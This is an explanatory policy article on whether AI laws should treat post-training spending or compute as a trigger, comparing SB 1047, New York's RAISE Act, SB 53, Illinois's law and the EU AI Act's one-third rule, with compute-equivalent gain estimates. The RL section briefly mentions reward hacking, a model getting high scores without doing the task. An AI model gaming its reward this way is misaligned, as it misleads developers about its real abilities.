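# Should AI regulation treat post-training spending as a marker of new capability?

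## What post-training is and what a spending trigger is meant to do

Post-training is the work that developers do on an artificial intelligence (AI) model after its first and largest training run. In that first run, called pre-training, the model learns broad patterns from text, code or images. Post-training then develops its ability to follow instructions, write working software or reason through a mathematics problem. For years, most progress came from making the first run bigger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

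The shift is awkward for regulators, who have mostly used the size of the training run to identify the models that worry them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such rules are spending triggers, which attach duties to a model once the money or computation ("compute") spent on it passes a stated amount. Some laws already count post-training towards that amount, but whether they should depends first on what post-training spending achieves.

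### How developers make a model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts these numbers. In pre-training, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the ones before it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights after every error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so most of the money goes to chips and a smaller share to collecting and cleaning the data. The result is a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is not yet very useful as an assistant.

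Many developers then add mid-training, a stage on selected data such as code, mathematics and worked instructions. The term's exact scope is unsettled. *OctoThinker* (2025) places the stage's compute and data requirements between those of pre-training and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) adds that developers usually keep some general pre-training data in the mix. The stage's purpose is clearer. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long documents among the skills it strengthens. Mid-training changes the model's weights and mainly requires chips and well-chosen data. A rule that counts only post-training would need to specify whether that includes mid-training.

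Fine-tuning comes next. The developer changes the model's weights by continuing training on a much smaller set of examples, often answers that people have written or labelled, so labour is a large part of the cost. Developers can avoid much of that labour through distillation, in which they fine-tune the model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The *International AI Safety Report* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model for about $10,000 using outputs from its reasoning model R1.

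Reinforcement learning (RL) also changes the weights, but the model has no example answer to copy. It attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. The scores may reflect human preferences or, for mathematics and code, come from a program that checks whether the answer is right. Start-ups now sell AI developers environments for these attempts (a copy of a spreadsheet program, say, or of a travel website), tasks to perform inside them, and graders. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered accounts from 18 people at these start-ups and at AI developers. A simple website replica costs around $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can reach $300,000. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. The compute for the attempts is extra, and one supplier,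 Mechanize, puts it at about $2,400 per task.

How much a model learns from that spending depends on how well the tasks suit it. If the model fails every attempt, or passes every one, the algorithm has no better attempt to favour, so the model doesn't improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start, and one suggested retiring a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. They also worried about reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. Two developers can therefore spend the same amount on RL and get very different models.

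The remaining ways to improve a system do not change the model's weights. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it plan, use tools, retry and check its work, and the money spent on it goes mostly to engineers' time. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs. Giving a model longer to work through intermediate steps can raise its performance considerably, but the added cost recurs with every use. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of compute rules, found that no existing threshold attaches obligations to inference.

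Training and use overlap more than this sequence suggests. Reasoning models need training to make good use of the extra time, and RL consists largely of running the model, because the model must produce every attempt that the grader scores.

### Compute and money

Laws count training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers. For most language models a developer can estimate the total with a short formula:

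training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold. A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved.

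The formula suits pre-training but can badly undercount the compute used in post-training. Suppose a developer has a model write 100 sample answers and then trains it on the best ten. The European Commission would count the compute behind all 100, provided the data are not publicly accessible, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. If the samples are equally long, generating them takes about 2 × 100 = 200 units of compute, where a unit is the number of parameters times the tokens in one sample. Training on the chosen ten takes another 6 × 10 = 60. Applying the formula only to the ten training samples would therefore count 60 of the 260 units, less than a quarter of the total. RL raises the same problem because the model makes many attempts at each task.

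Spending and compute can move in opposite directions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that machine-made data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, while data from human experts is expensive but takes almost none. A developer could therefore stay under a spending limit by relying on machine-made data, or under a compute limit by relying on expert data. Casper and colleagues recommend two independent thresholds, one for cost and one for compute, so that crossing either is enough to trigger regulation.

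Zhu and Kang's estimates in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* suggest how far the cost of human data can exceed the cost of compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns plain questions into database queries, took $360 of compute to train. They estimate that its 600 expert annotations cost about $60,000, roughly 167 times as much. Their comparison for the reasoning model MiniMax-M1 is weaker evidence. Its RL compute cost about $500,000, which they compare with $14 million, what 140,000 training samples would have cost if people had labelled each one for $100. The developer did not report paying that. For 2024 as a whole, Zhu and Kang estimate that the revenue of the large data-labelling companies was about 3.1 times the compute cost of training that year's leading models.

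Barber and Denain seem to find the reverse, with spending on RL environments far below spending on compute. Anthropic had reportedly discussed paying more than $1 billion for environments over a year, against a projected $19 billion of research compute at OpenAI in 2026. But environments are only part of what developers buy from people, and the two comparisons use different denominators. Zhu and Kang count only the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that these runs took about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute in 2024, and that the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. If a law refers to the "cost" of post-training without saying which of these expenses count, developers could honestly report figures that differ tenfold.

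### Three jobs a trigger could do

The most familiar use of a spending trigger is to select models for scrutiny. A regulator cannot examine every model, so it needs a quick way to exempt most of them and look harder at the rest. The relevant figure is the total that has gone into the model so far. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the general case for using compute this way, but only as an initial filter. It argues that crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should, with few exceptions, determine which safeguards the developer must adopt.

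A trigger might instead call for a fresh safety test. In this case the regulator already knows about the model and wants to know when its last test results are out of date. The relevant figure is the amount spent since that test rather than the total, because a very expensive model may have hardly changed since then. Heim and Koessler suggested repeating the tests periodically, and whenever an enhanced version amounts to a new family of models. They did not propose a spending threshold for this purpose.

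Many firms are downstream modifiers, meaning they alter a model that someone else made, and the law also has to say when such a firm is responsible for the result. The natural measure is the modification's compute as a share of the compute used to train the original model. Under the European Commission's approach, as the law firm Freshfields describes it, a modifier becomes the provider of the model, with a provider's duties, if its modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For an original model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, that means more than about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

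The one-third rule is easy to defend as a way to allocate responsibility, because a firm that has added that much computation has made a good part of the model and probably has the staff and records to answer for it. But the rule would hardly ever trigger re-testing. Heim and Koessler reported that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. On those figures, a firm could change a model's behaviour a great deal without coming near a third. RL budgets have grown since 2024, which may bring more modifications over the threshold, but the threshold would still measure the compute used rather than how much the model changed.

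### What makes a good marker

A marker should catch models that gained a capability that matters and exclude those that did not. Lowering the spending threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Post-training supplies plausible examples of both errors. Distillation can add skill for a few thousand dollars, far below any likely threshold, while a large RL budget spent on tasks the model never solves adds nothing. A regulator therefore needs models above a particular threshold to differ in capability from those below it, and a correlation between spending and skill across many models is not enough to show that.

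When the figure becomes known also matters. Heim and Koessler observe that companies plan large training runs carefully and can estimate the compute before they start, so a duty such as protecting the weights from theft can apply during the run. Post-training is harder to forecast because developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, and they may not know the total cost until they stop.

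Outsiders should be able to check the number. For compute, Heim and Koessler argue that companies that rent out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing regimes all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of verifying them. Spending is easier to check than compute when a developer buys answers from another company's model. Casper and colleagues note that the developer may not know how much compute produced those answers, but there is an invoice for them.

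Last, a marker should be hard to game. Heim and Koessler think compute does well here because, with a given design and training method, a developer that cuts compute also gives up capability. In their preliminary ranking of metrics, training compute rates "high" for ease of measurement, resistance to circumvention and outside verification, but only "medium" for its correlation with risk. It rates lower on risk because the connection is indirect and each step is imperfect: more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to increase capability, which tends to increase risk. Capability tests track risk somewhat better but are easier to manipulate.

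The argument so far is about pre-training. Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count post-training compute, although they accepted that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They gave three reasons: the statistical laws that link compute to performance describe pre-training, fine-tuning added little to total compute, and measuring compute again for every modified version would burden many firms. The second reason has weakened the most, because it relied on the small post-training budgets of the time.

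Heim later co-wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that took a different position. It recommended counting all computation that directly updates the deployed model's parameters, including fine-tuning and RL. It also reported that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened, and that frequent updates made it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. It kept the threshold as a way to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

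## The spending and compute triggers that legislators have written

Legislators have counted post-training, although Heim and Koessler advised leaving it out. A California bill gave fine-tuning a separate threshold. Laws in California, New York and Illinois now add post-training to one running total, while the European Union compares a firm's modification with the original model. The same post-training can therefore make a firm responsible for a model under one rule and have no effect under the others.

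### A separate threshold for fine-tuning

Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but it remains the clearest example of a trigger written for post-training. AGORA's archived text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists two ways for a model to become "covered". A developer could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tune a model that was already covered with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost above $10 million. In both cases, the developer would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training started, regardless of what it paid for its chips.

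The fine-tuning threshold determined who was responsible for a modified model. A firm that crossed it became a developer in its own right and had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Below the threshold, the bill treated the modified model as a "derivative", and the original developer had to take reasonable care that it did not cause or enable a catastrophe.

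A fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that a copy someone had fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative (unless they also combined it with other software), even though an unmodified copy was a derivative. This looks like a drafting error. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an earlier version that had no spending threshold for fine-tuned copies, so adding the $10 million threshold may have introduced the error.

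The dollar test would have made little difference at first. The bill's main threshold pairs 10^26 FLOP with $100 million, which works out to $1 per 10^18 FLOP. At that price, 3 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, three times the dollar test, so the compute figure would have decided most cases. Once the price of compute had fallen by more than two-thirds, the dollar test would have decided most cases instead, and each further fall would have let firms do more fine-tuning before the bill applied. The bill would also have raised its dollar amounts with inflation every year. From 2027, a state agency could have reset the compute figures but not the dollar amounts.

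Only some kinds of post-training spending could make a model covered. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". This plainly covers training on example answers but fits RL less well, because in RL the model produces its own attempts. The bill classed giving a model tools, removing its safeguards and building it into other software as "post-training modifications". The developer's protocol had to describe how its tests dealt with these modifications, but no amount of spending on them could make a model covered.

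The 10^26 figure mirrors the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out. The origins of the other figures are less clear. In the bill's findings, the Legislature described the benefits of AI and the danger of its use in weapons and cyberattacks, but gave no reason for 3 × 10^25 FLOP or for either dollar amount. The fine-tuning figure is 30% of the main threshold, so the drafters may have been thinking of a modification that adds roughly a third to the compute used to train the smallest covered model.

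### New York's dollar test and distillation clause

New York's legislators kept the $100 million test but replaced the fine-tuning threshold with one for distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, at first defined a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from such a model also counted if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

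The distillation clause came closest of these rules to covering cheap gains in capability, because its $5 million threshold was a twentieth of the main dollar figure. It would still have missed most of them. The act defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, so the clause did not cover a developer that trained an equally large model on a frontier model's answers. DeepSeek's distillation reportedly cost $10,000, one five-hundredth of the threshold.

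The act's duties also fell only on a "large developer", meaning one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A start-up that had distilled a frontier model for $6 million and trained nothing else would have had no duties, even though its model counted as a frontier model. In practice, the clause on distilled models stopped companies that were already large from leaving those models out.

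The act has no statement of findings and gives no reason for any of its figures. The $5 million figure seems unlikely to have come from the cost of distillation, because the New York State Senate had already used it in an earlier print of the bill to define a large developer. Under that definition, at least one of the developer's frontier models had to have cost $5 million or more.

"Compute cost" covered only "the final training run", at published American cloud prices. It left out experiments, synthetic data and payments to human experts. Epoch AI estimates that experiments, synthetic data and other research took about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The act didn't make clear whether a long RL stage after pre-training belonged to the final run or was a separate run, a serious omission for a law that measured spending.

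Amendments to the act removed both the dollar test and the distillation clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to replace it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

### One running total

New York took its replacement definition from a second California bill, SB 53, which Newsom had signed in September 2025. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's new wording as nearly verbatim. The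 Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same definition.

A running total avoids the question of where pre-training stops, since an operation counts the same at every stage. It also explicitly includes RL, which SB 1047 did not name. But it gives post-training no special significance. A modest round of fine-tuning would push a model pre-trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP over the 10^26 threshold, while a developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training could triple the total with RL and stay under it. Neither New York nor Illinois defines a "material modification". A change to scaffolding requires no training, so it would presumably add nothing to the total, however much it improved the model.

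The recorded reasons for the thresholds mostly concern consistency between states. New York took its compute definition from California's law, and the National Law Review reports that the revenue threshold adopted with it was meant to create "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes the Illinois law as building on the other two to create a state-led national standard. Consistency is a sensible aim for companies that operate in all three states, but it doesn't explain why danger should begin at 10^26. California's legislators recognised that the threshold might not be enough, finding in *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

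Federal policy has moved away from a fixed compute threshold. A 2026 executive order from the Trump administration set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gave no compute figure, leaving the choice to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

All three states use revenue to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A "large" developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's is meant for small developers. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about its models.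 Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. A well-funded start-up with revenue below the threshold could therefore spend heavily on post-training and have only the lighter duties.

The state laws cover models that change after release, but they don't use spending to identify them. In New York and Illinois, a developer must publish a new transparency report before it releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. A large developer's report must include a summary of its risk assessments. Neither legislature set a figure for "substantially". Each large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial, and it could use an amount of post-training compute, a test score or something else.

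The running total is weakest when an outside firm modifies a model, because the definition adds up the computation in the model but the duties fall on a developer. New York's text makes someone a frontier developer only if they themselves have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the 10^26 specification. A firm that fine-tunes another company's frontier model with a small amount of compute would therefore seem to have no duties under the act.

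Illinois came close to addressing the point directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) provided that if an unaffiliated person modified a model, the original maker would not be the frontier developer of the modified version. The person who modified it would be, if they met the definition for that version. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records that the Senate adopted this and two further amendments on 21 May 2026 and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5. The enacted definitions do not include the clause, so Illinois courts or regulators may have to decide who is responsible for a modified model.

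### Europe's one-third rule

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The American definitions allow neither exception.

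The Commission has explained its 10^23 FLOP threshold more fully than its 10^25 threshold. It treats models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if they can generate language, images or video. It chose that number because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data, and the AI Act's preamble gives one billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission had proposed a lower figure in its consultation, but raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples were research projects that the law should not cover. It calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for capability, but values having a single number that providers can estimate. The FAQ states the purpose of the 10^25 threshold, which is to identify models at least as capable as the most advanced, but gives no calculation for it.

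The Commission uses a third of the original training compute as a proxy for whether an outside firm's modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the test as a case-by-case judgement, with the one-third figure as a presumption. The Commission wanted a high threshold so that most firms could fine-tune models without a provider's duties, and it limited the documentation that a modifier must produce to the changes and the new training data. The FAQ does not explain why the Commission chose a third.

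A firm that modifies someone else's model often cannot know how much compute went into the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* gives the fallback thresholds, which are a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model. These are usually stricter than a threshold based on the original model's actual compute, because most models used more than the minimum for their class. For a base model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the fallback is a fifth of the true threshold. A firm planning a large modification therefore has a good reason to ask the original developer for the compute figure.

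None of this applies to the original maker. The Commission's 2025 draft would have treated a model as new once its maker's own changes used more than a third of the original compute, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final version dropped this rule. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the maker does after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model.

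That is less lenient than it sounds, because a maker's existing duties continue. It must keep its documentation up to date, and if the model poses systemic risk, it must also evaluate the model and manage risks from its development or use. But the maker could spend more on RL than it spent on pre-training, and the Commission would have no compute figure to indicate that the model needed reassessment.

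These rules appear not to have changed in 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became applicable on 27 July 2026 and was meant to simplify the AI Act and reduce its overlap with other rules. The firm also dates the guidelines on general-purpose models to 18 July 2026, but the European Commission says it published them on 18 July 2025, so the firm probably mistook the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, and since 2 August 2026 enforcement has included fines.

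### One model under every rule

Suppose a company trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and then either the company or an unrelated firm post-trains it with another 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At the price per FLOP implied by SB 1047, the base model costs about $50 million and the post-training about $20 million.

| Rule | The maker does the post-training | An outside firm does it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Not covered: the base is below 10^26 | Not covered: the base was never a covered model |
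| RAISE Act as first passed | Not covered: below 10^26 and $100 million | Not covered, for the same reason |
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois law | Not covered: the total is 7 × 10^25 | Not covered, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act and guidelines | Already presumed to pose systemic risk; no new model | Becomes a provider: 2 ÷ 5 is 40%, more than a third |

The American rules have no effect in either case. Doubling the post-training to 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have exceeded SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, but the bill still would not have applied, because it counted fine-tuning only when the base model was already covered. In Europe the result depends entirely on who did the post-training. The two finished models could have the same weights and abilities, yet only the outside firm's would have a new provider. That distinction suits a rule about responsibility, but it would be arbitrary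 as a marker of new capability.

The size of the base model also matters. If the outside firm applies the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP of post-training to a base model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, its share falls to about 17%. The firm is then no longer a provider in the EU, although its model is larger and probably more capable. Under SB 1047, the result would have been a derivative, and the original developer would have remained responsible. Under the state laws, the base was a frontier model before the outside firm modified it, and in New York at least, the firm has used too little compute of its own to count as a frontier developer.

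A base model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is the most awkward case. If its maker also does the post-training, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model becomes a frontier model halfway through that work. SB 53 and its two successors were written to cover this situation. If an outside firm does the post-training, the total is the same, but the maker used only 9 × 10^25 FLOP and the firm only 2 × 10^25. On the plainest reading of New York's text, neither is a frontier developer, so nobody in the state would have to report on the model even though it exceeds New York's threshold. The EU's one-third rule does not cover the firm either, because the firm used only 22% as much compute as the maker.

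## Estimates that convert cheap improvements into equivalent training compute

The state laws' running total counts fine-tuning and pre-training operations equally, which would be reasonable if both improved a model at about the same rate. But some post-training techniques use a thousandth of the training compute and seem to help as much as multiplying that compute by 20. Researchers have tried to put such techniques on a single scale by estimating how much extra training would have had the same effect.

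### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, called their measure the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it in four steps:

1. Measure how well a model trained with compute C performs without the technique.
2. Measure how well it performs with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score.
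4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it, so most of their figures are lower bounds. In a typical case, Toolformer, developers fine-tuned a model with about 6 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 10^19 FLOP, or roughly 0.1% of the 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP used in pre-training. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Translation did not improve significantly, even though one of the tools was a translator.

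The survey covered five kinds of technique: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. The table below gives one-time compute as a share of pre-training compute, and running compute as a multiple of what the model normally uses for each answer.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: fine-tune a model to use a calculator, search engine and calendar (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
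| Prompting: show the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on two maths benchmarks; less on other maths tests | None | Up to 10× |
| Scaffolding: explore a tree of attempts, testing and reflecting on each (LATS) | Over 10 on coding | None | About 80× |
| Choosing: generate 100 answers and submit the one that a second model rates highest | Over 26 on maths | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data: have a model write coding puzzles, then train it on solutions that a program has checked | Over 22 on coding | 0.04% | Unchanged |
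| Data: fine-tune a small model on a larger model's explained answers (Orca) | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Data: fine-tune on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier benchmarks; over 67 on harder ones | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than 5-fold increase in training compute would, and many matched an increase of more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Epoch AI's summary, which has the same title as the paper, condensed these results to 5 to 20 times the compute for under 1% of the cost. Heim and Koessler based their 5- to 20-fold figure on the same work.

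The headline figure excludes human labour and the compute needed to run the model, which can be large. Choosing among 100 answers takes 200 model runs for each question, 100 to write the answers and 100 to rate them. One of the surveyed techniques improved the rating model by training it on human judgements of 800,000 reasoning steps. This training used about 0.001% as much compute as pre-training, but at five seconds a step, the labelling would have taken more than 1,100 hours.

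Individual estimates are rough, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. They estimated the gain from step-by-step prompting by comparing two sizes of Google's PaLM model, but the larger one had too little training for its size, which made the technique look better than it was. Repeating the estimate with more recent models gave smaller gains. The measure is also unreliable when extra training hardly improves a score, because even a modest improvement then converts into an enormous amount of compute. Assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, they estimated that training on the cleaned scientific papers was equivalent to 1,700 times more compute on one maths benchmark, and 1.2 million times more when combined with a majority vote among the model's answers. They considered some of these figures implausibly high. The measure is meaningless for tasks that require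 a tool, such as a web browser, because no amount of training will let a model do them without it.

The survey covers models only up to GPT-4, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but later estimates are similar in size. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a gain of 10 for reasoning models on three science and mathematics benchmarks. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) includes data in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a gain of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless advise regulators to assume savings of up to tenfold, partly because some distilled models are about a tenth the size of their teachers. A smaller student may be less capable than its teacher, so 10 is better read as an upper limit.

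The most awkward result for a spending trigger is that the compute a technique uses is only loosely related to its gain. Davidson and colleagues thought that techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute for either fine-tuning or running the model, but the one-time compute alone shows no clear order. Training on the cleaned papers took 250 times as large a share of the original compute as training on self-written puzzles, yet it brought a smaller gain on the easier benchmarks. The tests differ, so this isn't an exact ranking. But a trigger set at 1% of the original compute would have missed Toolformer, the puzzles and the answer-rating model. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, 1% is 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the fine-tuning threshold in SB 1047.

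### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos worried that a developer could evade a compute threshold by training a model to just below it and then "fine-tuning" the model on general-purpose data with enough compute for another large training run. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. They thought counting all fine-tuning would be impractical, because Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it used more than 15% as much compute as the original training, the point at which they argued it could create new general capabilities.

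They took the figure from the Chinchilla paper of 2022, in which Hoffmann and colleagues measured how a model's test loss falls as training compute rises. Test loss is the model's prediction error on text that it did not see in training. From the paper's data, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that random variation in the loss was about 1%, so they required a fall of 2% to be 95% confident of a real improvement. They treated loss as proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. If a developer multiplies compute by x, the loss is then multiplied by x^(−0.15), and setting that equal to 0.98 gives:

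x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

A 2% fall in loss therefore takes 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15% to avoid false alarms.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that enough training could reduce the loss to zero. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error remains however long the training lasts, which the Chinchilla equation represents with a constant. If four-fifths of a model's loss is unavoidable, a 2% fall in the total requires a 10% fall in the remaining fifth. The developer would then need about twice the compute (0.9^(−1/0.15) ≈ 2.02) to get the improvement that Pistillo and Villalobos expected from 15% more.

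A 2% fall is also only the smallest change that a researcher could distinguish from noise, and it does not show that the model can do anything new. Heim and Koessler point out that capabilities can appear to jump while loss falls gradually, partly because many tests give no credit for nearly correct answers.

Applying the result to fine-tuning is harder still to justify. The Chinchilla curve describes pre-training on broad data, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the data to suit a purpose. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, note that researchers have not agreed on a formula for how performance scales with fine-tuning on example answers, and that results depend heavily on the set-up. Fine-tuning can also evidently add useful skill with well under 15% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves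 cite three families of models whose fine-tuning took less than 10%, and write that it can have "a significant impact", particularly on narrow tasks. In a footnote, they mention a technique that greatly improved performance using between 0.1% and 1%.

The rule makes more sense as a test for disguised retraining. A developer that uses 15% of the original compute to train on additional general-purpose data is probably continuing pre-training, and the Chinchilla curve is at least relevant to that case.

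Their worked example has a mistake. They write that, with a 15% rule, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold of 10^26. But 15% of 1.5 × 10^25 is 2.25 × 10^24, which brings the total to about 1.7 × 10^25, roughly a sixth of the threshold. To reach 10^26, the developer would have to add about 5.7 times the compute used for the base model. A 15% addition reaches the threshold only if the base model was trained with at least about 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The mistake may come from taking 15% of the threshold instead of 15% of the base model's compute.

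They used the mistakenly low figure to argue that the rule would be practical because fewer than ten developers appeared to have trained models above 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. With the corrected figure, the rule would be even easier to administer, but it would cover far fewer models than they suggest.

### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer or user can also improve results without any training, by letting the model do more work on each problem. Davidson and colleagues give AlphaCode as one example. It writes many candidate programs for a coding problem and then selects a few to submit. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates beat a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand. Writing 1,000 times as many candidates therefore made up for using about a hundredth of the training compute.

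Pistillo and Villalobos give general rates for substituting inference compute for training compute. Raising inference compute two or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the normal level for a model's training budget usually saves about two orders of training compute, after which performance levels off. In mathematics and coding, performance keeps improving for longer, and five or six orders of inference compute save three or four of training compute.

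They recommended converting extra inference into training compute and adding it to a model's total. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request, but its developer uses 10^15. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to two orders of magnitude more training compute, so the model counts as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. The error makes little difference to the result because, by their own account, general performance levels off after two or three orders of magnitude. The bigger, practical problem is that a regulator would need to know how much compute the model used for each request, which can vary between customers.

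Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that the exchange threatened the whole approach of regulating by training compute. Earlier research suggested that one order of inference was often worth between half an order and a full order of pre-training, and Ord took 0.7 as a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

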